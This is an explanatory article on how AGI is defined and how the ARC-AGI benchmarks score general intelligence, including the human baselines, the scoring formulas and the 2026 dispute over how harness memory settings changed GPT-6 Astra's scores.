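# How benchmarks such as ARC-AGI are used to judge general intelligence, and why AI developers hesitate to use the label

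## What do people mean by artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose ability is general and at least at the human level. Researchers disagree about what has to be general and how to measure it. This disagreement was clear on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That day the ARC Prize foundation, which builds a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, reported that the model scored 62.7% on the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, under one test set-up and 99.9% under another. The foundation wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was not claiming that the model is AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

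These two readings conflict less directly than they seem to, because ARC Prize and OpenAI have published different definitions of AGI. Fortune (2026) called AGI "stubbornly amorphous" and reported that some computer scientists avoid the term, saying that nobody can define or measure it.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that new technology could set off an arms race. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could take the place of human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples included managing a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. The systems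 would not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in such work.

The term appeared again, independently, around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he recalls that he emailed friends for alternatives and that Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Someone pointed out Gubrud's paper to Goertzel a few years later. He preferred the new phrase to "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, partly because the philosopher John Searle had already given "strong AI" a different meaning. But he had doubts about the new phrase too, because no real system is totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is.

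Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, put his suggestion in 2001 and quote the definition that the book eventually carried. It covers systems with some self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve varied complex problems and can learn to solve new ones that they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". Learning is part of the definition here, whereas Gubrud had stressed the replacement of human workers. (Burnell and colleagues also quote Gubrud, but without the words "industrial or military", which makes his definition look more abstract than it was.)

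### Three families of definition

Most current definitions fall into one of three families: economic, breadth or learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts them more finely, into five families based on what each counts as an achievement, plus a sixth position, which is to refuse to give a yes-or-no verdict. The preprint also warns that two definitions can both use the term "human-level" and have little in common, if one measures the work a system produces and the other measures how efficiently it learns.

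**Economic.** OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The best evidence for AGI in this sense would be employers handing over whole jobs across many occupations, with a record of how often a person had to step in. Tests of office tasks are weaker evidence. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) explains AGI in the Charter's words and gives OpenAI's figure for Astra on part of OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test. The model scored 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes a task. This result is relevant to paid work, but it does not show that the model can do a whole job.

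The Charter's definition requires autonomy. It also covers physical work, since building, nursing and driving are economically valuable, so a system confined to a computer would have to reach "most" through screen work alone. The definition leaves open whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, and whether the humans are average workers or the best in their trade. It doesn't require the ability to learn, so a system that already knew every common job but could never learn another would meet it for as long as the jobs stayed the same. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but neither restates nor replaces the Charter's definition.

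**Breadth.** Some definitions compare a system with people across the range of mental tasks. An early version from Legg and Goertzel, as The Decoder summarises it, describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. This leaves open which tasks and which people count. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to answer both questions in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as a system able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they take their list of abilities from a long-established theory of human intelligence.

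Some researchers judge general intelligence by comparing an AI system's scores across a range of tasks with people's. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then place the system within the human range on each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) instead sorts systems into levels. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A system with one severe weakness could meet a standard based on most tasks but fail one that requires it to score above the human median on all ten faculties.

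Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills and the sense of touch, and they leave economic value to other work, noting that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate scale. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to all these definitions, arguing that restricting a definition to cognitive tasks excludes abilities such as walking, and that human cognition is itself not very general, so matching it is an odd test of generality. The first objection applies unevenly, since Burnell and colleagues do include motor movements among the outputs they would test. The second is harder to answer, because anyone who uses people as the standard is measuring likeness to people and has to argue separately that this amounts to generality.

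**Learning.** ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Behind this definition is a formal theory by François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) records a version of his definition in which the system must solve new problems that nobody designed or trained it for. Testing for this therefore requires unfamiliar tasks and a measure of how much experience the system needs to master them. In ARC-AGI-3, a system plays small games without instructions, and ARC Prize measures its efficiency by comparing its number of moves with that of people who had also never seen the games.

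*AI Must Embrace Specialization* favours learning definitions because they come with an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. This is an advantage, though someone must still choose the tasks and decide how much prior knowledge to allow. These definitions leave out present usefulness. A system that learns quickly could qualify without knowing any law or accounting, and without having done any useful work. ARC Prize's definition is also broader than its tests. "Any skill a human can" acquire would include swimming, but the tests consist of abstract puzzles on a screen. Learning quickly within one game also does not show that the system will still have the skill next week.

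### One system, three verdicts

Suppose a company builds an office agent that drafts contracts, closes the monthly accounts and answers tax queries better than experienced professionals, all without supervision. The agent has no lasting memory, so if a manager teaches it a new invoicing procedure on Monday, it follows the procedure all day, but a week later she has to teach it again from the start. When it meets a puzzle game it has never seen, it solves the game in 400 moves, while the median person takes 100.

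The agent may well be AGI under the Charter's definition, depending on how much of the economy consists of work like this. If wages are the right measure and such work accounts for 55% of them, the agent outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If the share is 45%, the agent doesn't meet the definition. Its forgetfulness matters only to the extent that teaching it repeatedly costs money or makes the results worse.

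Under definitions based on breadth, the agent narrowly falls short of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues award up to 10 points for each of ten abilities and reserve the name AGI for a score of 100. If the agent earned full marks on eight abilities, half marks for reasoning about new problems and nothing for storing long-term memories, it would score 85. They discuss a similar system, which scores 90% but has no long-term memory storage, and conclude that a form of "amnesia" would severely limit it whatever its total. The "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues is more forgiving because it covers most tasks, not all of them, and Aguilera Briones notes that this level matches most earlier ideas of AGI. The agent could therefore meet one breadth-based definition and fail another.

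The agent is not AGI by ARC Prize's definition, because it needs four times as much experience as a person to master something new. It is also doubtful that the agent has acquired the invoicing skill at all if it loses the skill within a week.

The learning definition is not simply the strictest, because a system could meet ARC Prize's definition but not the Charter's. Such a system might pick up any new game or procedure as fast as a person and remember it, but not yet have been taught any accounting or law. The definitions do seem to converge in the long run, since a system that could learn anything people learn, as fast as they do, would eventually be able to do their jobs, given time and a body. But a system could meet one definition years before it met another, so this convergence is little help in deciding whether AGI has arrived.

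Aguilera Briones ran a comparable exercise on a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The systems met a definition based on task performance but did not meet definitions based on human ability tests or skill acquisition. The economic definition could not be applied without evidence that AI was substituting for labour. Aguilera Briones scored alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and acknowledges that others still need to repeat the exercise. The individual results may already be out of date, but they differ because each family of definitions measures a different thing, and that has not changed.

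### The vocabulary of testing

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. It works much like a school exam and can go wrong in similar ways.

One of those ways is that pupils have already seen the exam. The equivalent for AI is *contamination*, where the test tasks, or close copies of them, are in the data on which a developer trained the model. This can happen by accident when the tasks are public, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies sometimes inflate their numbers by training on material very similar to the test. They suggest rewording the questions, or asking similar but distinct ones, to see whether performance holds up. Test makers also use a *hidden test set* of tasks they keep from the public. ARC Prize has both semi-private and private tasks. It gives the semi-private tasks to outside models during testing, which exposes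 them to a limited extent, and uses the private tasks only in sealed competitions. Both of Astra's headline scores are for semi-private tasks.

A model's score also depends on its *harness*, the software around it during a test, which determines what the model sees, remembers and can do. Astra's two scores came from two harnesses: one let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote, and the other let it use OpenAI's own features for preserving its reasoning. Burnell and colleagues think that evaluators should test whole systems, tools included, because those are what people actually use. They concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent on being handed a calculator. It is therefore worth checking that rival models had the same help. Franzen points out that the 98.6% OpenAI published for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 came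 from the company's own harness, while the models it was compared with could have run under other configurations.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. ARC-AGI-3 became nearly saturated in half a year. When the test was new, in spring 2026, Semafor reported that top models scored below 1% and suggested that a rapid rise could be an early warning of AGI. A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room to distinguish better systems from worse ones, at least in that harness, and it does not measure how much ability lies beyond the test.

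*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A mathematics exam in difficult English, for example, partly measures reading. Hendrycks and colleagues treat success on a dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient for mastering the underlying task. The problem is worse for AGI because the quality being measured depends on the definition. ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on ARC Prize's own definition, since it measures how efficiently a system learns something new. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI challenge under on-the-spot reasoning, one of their ten abilities, so a perfect result could supply at most 10 of the 100 points they require. The score is at best indirect evidence of AGI under the Charter's definition, because the games are very different from any paid job.

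## How does ARC-AGI turn general intelligence into a score?

Chollet (2019) introduced the first ARC-AGI puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which argued about what AI researchers should measure. The collection was called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and "AGI" was added later to avoid confusion with other benchmarks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Researchers had mostly been measuring skill, such as how well a program played chess or labelled photographs. Chollet thought skill was weak evidence of intelligence because developers can raise it with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

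Developers can give a system skill by building in knowledge. A chess program will play well if its programmers give it strong openings and sound rules for judging a position, but the understanding of chess is theirs. Developers can also give a system skill through training data. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which beat champions at the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of tens of thousands of years. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people far below champion level found, within days, reliable ways to beat it. With enough practice, a system can do well mostly because it has met the same situations before, so its record is little evidence of how it would handle a new one.

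Skill is a reasonable sign of intelligence in people. They are born knowing nothing about chess and have limited time to practise, so a strong player must have learned efficiently. That inference fails for a machine whose developers can add as much knowledge and practice as they can pay for.

### The formula behind the test

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. His formal measure, much simplified, is:

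> intelligence ≈ the average, over all tasks in the scope, of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The *scope* is the range of tasks the system is judged on. *Priors* are what the system knows about a task before it starts learning, and *experience* is what it then picks up from training. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much the test differs from the training. If a child practises adding two-digit numbers and the test consists of more two-digit sums, the difficulty is close to zero. It's higher if the test also contains subtraction.

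Chollet expresses the last three quantities as fractions of the shortest computer program that performs a task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program that the system's starting knowledge supplies. Experience is the fraction that training supplies, counting only information that is relevant and new to the system, so seeing the same example twice adds nothing. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction missing from the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training material alone.

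Suppose two systems reach the same skill, which we can call 1, on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both get 0.2 of the solution from training. The first system's developers had built in 0.6 of the solution, and the second's had built in 0.2. The first system scores 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63, and the second scores 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25. An ordinary benchmark would show a tie, but by Chollet's measure the second system is twice as intelligent on this task because it had less to start from. (The full formula also weights tasks by how much the assessor values them and averages over the different courses of training a system might receive.)

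Nobody can calculate this for a real AI system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job, and outsiders rarely know what a commercial model learned in training. Chollet admitted in 2019 that the benchmark did not quantify generalisation difficulty, and he hoped to estimate it later from how well people did on each task.

ARC-AGI computes only the skill term, as the percentage of tasks a system solves. Its designers try to control the other terms through their choice of tasks. They limit priors by using tasks that require only knowledge practically everyone has, limit experience by giving only a few examples per task, and try to keep generalisation difficulty high by making every task new. This works fairly well for people, who have roughly the same basic knowledge and little practice at such puzzles. It works less well for a model trained on much of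 the internet, possibly including thousands of grid puzzles, because the score is the same whether or not the model needed that training.

### From the theory to coloured grids

An ARC task consists of small grids with at most 30 rows and 30 columns, in which each cell has one of ten colours. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, usually three, in which an unstated rule has turned the first grid into the second. They then get a new input grid and have to draw the output themselves, with every cell correct.

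The priors come from *core knowledge*, a theory in developmental psychology which holds that human thinking builds on a few systems that appear early in life. Chollet took four kinds of knowledge from it:

- objects, including the idea that they hold together and persist
- goals, such as a line that travels towards a target
- small numbers, counting and comparison
- basic geometry, such as symmetry, rotation and containment

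Children typically have this knowledge before age four, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. The tasks require no language or facts about the world. Public training tasks introduce all the core knowledge a system will need. In its launch post for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) compares this to learning arithmetic symbols before solving equations with them.

Novelty is harder to guarantee, because a puzzle is no longer new once someone publishes it. ARC-AGI-1 therefore keeps 100 tasks private for competitions, alongside 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks. In mid-2024 ARC Prize added 100 semi-private tasks for testing commercial models.

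The test-taker gets two attempts at each test grid (Chollet originally allowed three). ARC Prize says it allows a second attempt because some tasks are ambiguous by design, and because it limits the effect of mistakes or ambiguities the designers missed.

### A puzzle worked through

The following puzzle is invented but has the form of an easy ARC-AGI-1 task. Every grid has blue shapes on a black background.

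In the first example, the input has a single blue cell near the top and a bar of three blue cells at the bottom. In the output, the bar is red and nothing else has changed. The rule could be that the lowest shape turns red, or the longest, or the one with the most cells, or any shape with at least three cells.

The second example has a square block of four blue cells at the top and a bar of two at the bottom. This time the block turns red, so the rule can't be that the lowest shape turns red.

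The third example has a straight bar of four cells and, below it, a block two cells high and three wide. The block turns red and the bar stays blue. The rule can't be that the longest shape turns red, because the bar is longer than the block. It also can't be that every shape with at least three or four cells turns red, because the bar has four cells and stayed blue, although a four-cell shape turned red in the second example. The simplest rule left is that the largest shape in the grid turns red.

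The test grid is seven cells by seven and contains three blue shapes: a two-cell bar in the top left corner, a five-cell plus sign in the middle and a three-cell bar in the bottom right corner. The correct answer is the same grid with the plus sign changed to red. An answer with one of the 49 cells wrong would fail.

Solving this takes very little knowledge. The test-taker has to see touching cells of one colour as a single object, count the cells and compare the totals. But "everything except the smallest shape turns red" also fits all three examples, because each contained exactly two shapes, and by that rule the three-cell bar would turn red too. Most people would probably try "the largest" first because it is simpler, and they could use the second attempt for the alternative.

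### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

A computer can solve the puzzle above by *brute-force search*, without anything that looks like insight. Suppose a programmer writes a library of 100 operations, such as "select the largest shape", "turn red" and "rotate". There are 10,000 ways to perform two of them in order. A program can try them all on the examples, keep any sequence that gives the right outputs and apply it to the test grid. In Chollet's terms, the programmer supplied the priors by writing the library, and most of the remaining work was computation.

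ARC-AGI-1 proved seriously vulnerable to brute-force search. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks, but that all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by variants of brute-force search. Nearly half the test was therefore open to a method that its makers did not regard as intelligent. Every major competition from 2020 to 2024 also used the same 100 private tasks, and each published score gave entrants a little information about them. The public evaluation tasks also seemed easier than the private ones, which made scores on the two sets hard to compare.

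ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same grid format and the same two attempts. The designers removed every task that an entry had solved in 2020 from the evaluation sets and wrote new tasks that combine several ideas. One task requires the test-taker to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. Another requires placing objects one after another, with each position depending on the previous one. Some rules depend on context, so shapes might stack up on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outlines. Some tasks contain symbols, such as a key of coloured rectangles with holes, where each rectangle shows what colour to give other shapes with the same number of holes.

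Combining rules makes brute force take much more computation. With the library of 100 operations, there are 10,000 possible two-step sequences and 10 billion possible five-step sequences. The program may also need operations the programmer never thought of, such as one for reading a key. ARC Prize concedes that brute force could still solve ARC-AGI given unlimited time and resources, but argues that intelligence lies in finding a solution efficiently.

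The changes also made the test harder for people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the interactive successor, gives average times of about 30 seconds for a task in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for one in ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues give 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which is still about five times the ARC-AGI-1 average. Either figure makes it hard to accept the launch post's claim that ARC-AGI-2 keeps "the same relative ease for humans." The designers also dropped tasks that programs had solved and studied the weaknesses of current AI systems before writing new ones. Low scores at the launch were therefore partly a product of the design, and are weaker evidence about AI in general than the same scores on an unselected set of puzzles would have been.

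The new version has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each: public, semi-private and private. ARC Prize used results from human testers to match the difficulty of the three sets, so people's average accuracy on them differs by no more than one percentage point. If a system does much better on the public set than on the private one, a difference in difficulty is no longer a likely explanation.

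ARC Prize also began to publish the cost per task beside every score. Its launch table listed people at $17 a task and an early version of OpenAI's o3 model at $200 a task, though o3's estimated score was only 4%. The $17 reflects what ARC Prize paid people, including attendance fees, and it thinks a human solution really costs closer to $2 to $5. The rules of the 2025 competition limited cost by giving entrants about $50 worth of computing to attempt 240 tasks, or roughly 20 cents a task.

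Cost is a sensible defence against brute force, but it differs from the efficiency in Chollet's formula, which divides by prior knowledge and experience. The dollar figure covers only the computing a system uses during the test, so a model can be cheap to run because its developer spent heavily on training it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 later scored 52.9% at $1.90 a task, a small fraction of what ARC Prize had paid its human testers, but neither number measures how much training data the model had needed to reach that score.

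### Two different human scores

ARC-AGI-1 lacked a proper human baseline. Two people had tried the private tasks, scoring 97% and 98%, and outside researchers had tested paid online workers on the public ones. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public in a San Diego conference room, in three rounds between November 2024 and May 2025. They worked alone at computers for 90 minutes and received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's results and their occupation, technical experience or self-reported aptitude for puzzles, and take this as a sign that the tasks don't reward specialist knowledge.

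ARC Prize included a task in ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. This rule is the basis for the statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, and for the 100% score that ARC Prize's launch table gives for a human panel. No one person had to solve every task to produce that figure, and the same table gives the average person's score as 60%.

Several other percentages are in circulation, and they count different things:

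| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved | ARC Prize |
| 75% | Successful attempts on the final tasks, aggregated task by task | Chollet and colleagues |
| 66% | Test grids solved, out of all those attempted, aggregated over every attempt | Chollet and colleagues |
| 62% | Successful attempts on all candidate test grids, including those later dropped | Chollet and colleagues |
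| 60% | The average person, in the launch table | ARC Prize |

The 60% may be slightly too high for the semi-private tasks, which matter most. *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from a chart in the technical paper that about 4.8 people solved the typical semi-private task. Since 9 or 10 people attempted each task on average, the average person would score 53% or lower. The post suggests that the 75% is higher because it mostly reflects the large public training set, which contains easier tasks.

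Another objection in the post is that two successes may not be enough to show that a task is fair. Some tasks might have several equally good answers, or depend on an idea that only a few people happen to have. Such tasks can pass by chance. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, the probability that at least two succeed is about 26%. As a further check, ARC Prize had two more testers complete every task in the three evaluation sets, so the weakest candidate tasks were probably less likely to be included than this calculation implies.

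On the other hand, the average may understate what people can do when they persist. Testers had 90 minutes and earned money for each task solved, so they could earn more by abandoning a difficult puzzle for an easier one. Chollet and colleagues counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked at a task for ten seconds and moved on would have lowered the average as much as someone who worked hard and failed.

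A system that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-2 has thus done better than the average tester, although it looks far behind when the human score beside it is 100%. Comparing the human panel's scores on the two versions of the test can also mislead, because the 98% listed for ARC-AGI-1 in the launch table comes from its public evaluation tasks, while the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 results from its selection rule. Those scores make the newer test look slightly easier for people, but the average human score in the same table is lower on ARC-AGI-2, at 60% compared with 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1.

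### A human idea of intelligence

Human judgement enters the test at every stage. The priors come from a theory about human infants. People wrote the tasks, and ARC Prize kept only those that other people could solve. Even the correct answer depends on what people find natural. In the worked puzzle, "the largest shape" beats "everything except the smallest" because it seems simpler to us, but a different kind of mind might find the second rule simpler. The objection that a human standard measures likeness to people rather than generality therefore applies especially strongly to ARC-AGI.

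The list of core knowledge priors is also unsettled. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on a program for solving ARC tasks, notes that psychologists first described four main systems of core knowledge, with a possible fifth for social understanding, and have since expanded the list to six. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) points out that ARC uses only part of human core knowledge. That part is also hard to specify. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), what counts as an object can depend on the context, even in a small grid. Someone who builds a machine to take the test therefore can't put it on equal terms with a person by simply copying in a standard list of priors.

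Chollet's 2019 paper answers the main objection to judging general intelligence by a human standard. He accepts that human intelligence is specialised, but argues that every other kind must be too. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that, averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving method does better than any other. General intelligence can therefore only mean generality within some range of problems. People, for example, are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one, although the two problems are mathematically very similar. The range that matters to us is the human one, so Chollet considers a human-centred standard both legitimate and necessary. A fair comparison between people and machines then requires tasks that presuppose only knowledge both can have.

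This is a good answer to anyone who wants a neutral test, since no such test could exist, but it also limits what a high score can mean. Chollet claimed that ARC could measure a "human-like form of general fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, which is a narrower claim than people often read into the results.

His reply also leaves open whether coloured grids are a good sample of what human intelligence can do. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that all ARC tasks have the same structure, with a single correct answer found by working out the simplest rule that combines known operations. Many human problems aren't like this. A person deciding how to settle a family quarrel has no example pairs to study and no answer key, and a system could become very good at finding compact rules for grids without being any use there.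 Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had not established the test's validity, and that it might not capture core knowledge well.

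## Why did one model score both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3?

GPT-6 Astra earned both scores on the same semi-private games. The main difference between the two runs was how much of its earlier thinking the model could keep from one move to the next. This kind of memory would have mattered little in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2, where a model sees all the examples at once and then answers. In ARC-AGI-3, a player discovers the rules over dozens or hundreds of moves, so forgetting what it has learned hurts its performance.

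### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. Each uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Players use some combination of five keys, an undo button and cell selection, depending on the game. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what winning involves or what the keys do.

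*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's paper on the test, lists four things a player has to do: explore, build a model of the game, work out the goal, and plan. In a made-up example, the screen shows a small blue square, grey walls and a hollow yellow box. The player presses a key and the square moves up. Another key moves it right, over a striped patch, and the square turns yellow. The player now knows some of the rules but still has to guess the goal. Perhaps the square must be yellow when it enters the box. The player can plan a route only after making this guess, and if nothing happens when the square arrives, the guess was wrong.

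Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoid letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", but they do assume some simple physics, such as gravity, and the idea that some objects pursue goals of their own. They also check whether one program could solve two games in no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. If so, the games are probably too similar. They use random play to find levels that a player could win by luck.

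ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, which contain 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that plays them. Another 55 are semi-private and the last 55 are private. These hidden games include many mechanics that never appear in the public ones, so practising on the public set should be of limited help.

### From moves to a percentage

ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the system's number of moves, or actions, with a human baseline:

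> level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

ARC Prize scores a level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the number the system took, then squaring the result. In its documentation's example, the baseline is 10 actions, so a system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the squaring, a system that took twice as many actions as people would score 50%, which ARC Prize thought too generous. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think for any length of time before each one without lowering its score.

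To save money, ARC Prize also ends an official run once a model has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, according to its paper. A completed level therefore scores at least 4%, and the system in the 100-action example would have reached the limit at 50 actions and scored nothing.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose a system matches the baseline on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many moves as people on levels 2 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its score for the game is:

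> (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 100% + 4 × 25% + 5 × 0%) ÷ 15 ≈ 37%

The overall result is the average across all the games.

A system that is faster than the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, which helps offset a slower level in the same game. (The formula in the paper squares the 1.15, which would allow about 132%, but the paper's text and the documentation both give 115%.) A game's total score still cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A system that finishes four levels out of five can get at most 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%, however quickly it plays them.

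### Who sets the human baseline?

ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore has the same basis as the claim about ARC-AGI-2 and does not describe a typical player.

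ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 14 April 2026, reports that all ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. Across the 25 public games, the published figures add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48% under the official scoring. The newsletter writer Alberto claims in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, which neither figure supports.

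The baseline has changed since the launch. In March, The Decoder reported that it was the second-best of ten first-time players. In its April post, ARC Prize replaced this with the median player on each level and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. It explained that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the shortest solution out of reach, so a strict baseline penalized bad luck as well as bad reasoning. It also said that a player who comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100%.

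ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a percentage point. The launch scores changed by less than that. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had led in March with 0.37%, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led the revised table with 0.50%. Articles from March and September therefore give different baselines, and each can be right for its date.

ARC Prize calculates the median for each level using only the people who completed it. It ranks them from fewest moves to most and takes the slower of the two middle players if the number is even. The baseline is therefore third place when four or five people complete the level, and second place, as under the old rule, when two or three do. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people reached the end, so the new rule didn't change the baseline for those games' final levels, which have the largest weight. Because the ranking leaves out people who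 got stuck, a system that scores 100% has matched a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than matching a typical tester.

momom2, a critic on the forum LessWrong, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to produce a large gap. The complaint is fair as far as those two numbers go, since the first counts games that at least two people finished and the second also measures efficiency. A comparison on the same measure would set something like OpenAI's 48% for people against less than 1% for the models, on different sets of games. That would still have been an enormous gap. momom2 also objects that the scoring hides performance above the human level. The 115% limit does have this effect, and it became relevant within six months.

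### What a model remembers between moves

Until September 2026, ARC Prize used one official set-up, which it now calls the Standard harness. After each move, the model gets the new state of the game and a record of earlier moves, including whatever it wrote in its replies. It can read in the prompt that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. Its private reasoning, the long working-out that a modern model produces before it replies, does not carry over, so the model has no record of its earlier plans except what it wrote in its replies.

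According to OpenAI, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 pictures. ARC Prize's paper mentions a level that takes about 50 actions. On a level that long, the harness could drop the record of the first moves before the model finished.

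The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. It also uses *compaction*, in which the system condenses a long conversation into a summary and continues from there, instead of dropping old information. Each company supplies its own version of these features. Neither harness gives the model extra tools by default, and ARC Prize's testing policy rules out web search because it could leak the semi-private games.

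### The Duke University test

ARC Prize originally kept harnesses out of its official scores because engineers who know the games can build strategies into the software, and the score then partly reflects the engineers' work. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made.

Its main experimental evidence came from a harness built by a team at Duke University. The harness let a model run Python code to search and reorganise its record of past moves. The team had access to only three public games, and the model solved all three in about as many moves as people needed. ARC Prize then tried the harness on the full public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

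Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the Duke team had used to build its harness. If anything, the 97.1% on TR87 shows the harness carrying over to a game it was not built on. BP35 may simply be harder, since 2 of 14 people finished it in ARC Prize's own tests, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. The Decoder, however, described the results as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one, and the paper similarly concludes that harnesses built with knowledge of some games do not carry over to others.

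The result is better evidence for another of the paper's conclusions, that the models could read the grids well enough to play. Something else limited their performance, and memory was an obvious candidate because the Duke software mainly helped the model use its own history.

### The dispute of July 2026

Official scores stayed very low through the spring. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8% in early July, about 18 times GPT-5.5's score, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July.

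OpenAI found the 7.8% puzzling because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI employees Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders looked at the recorded games and saw that the model spent a long time on each move but made little progress. They concluded that it had to interpret the game from scratch on every move. When they turned on retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

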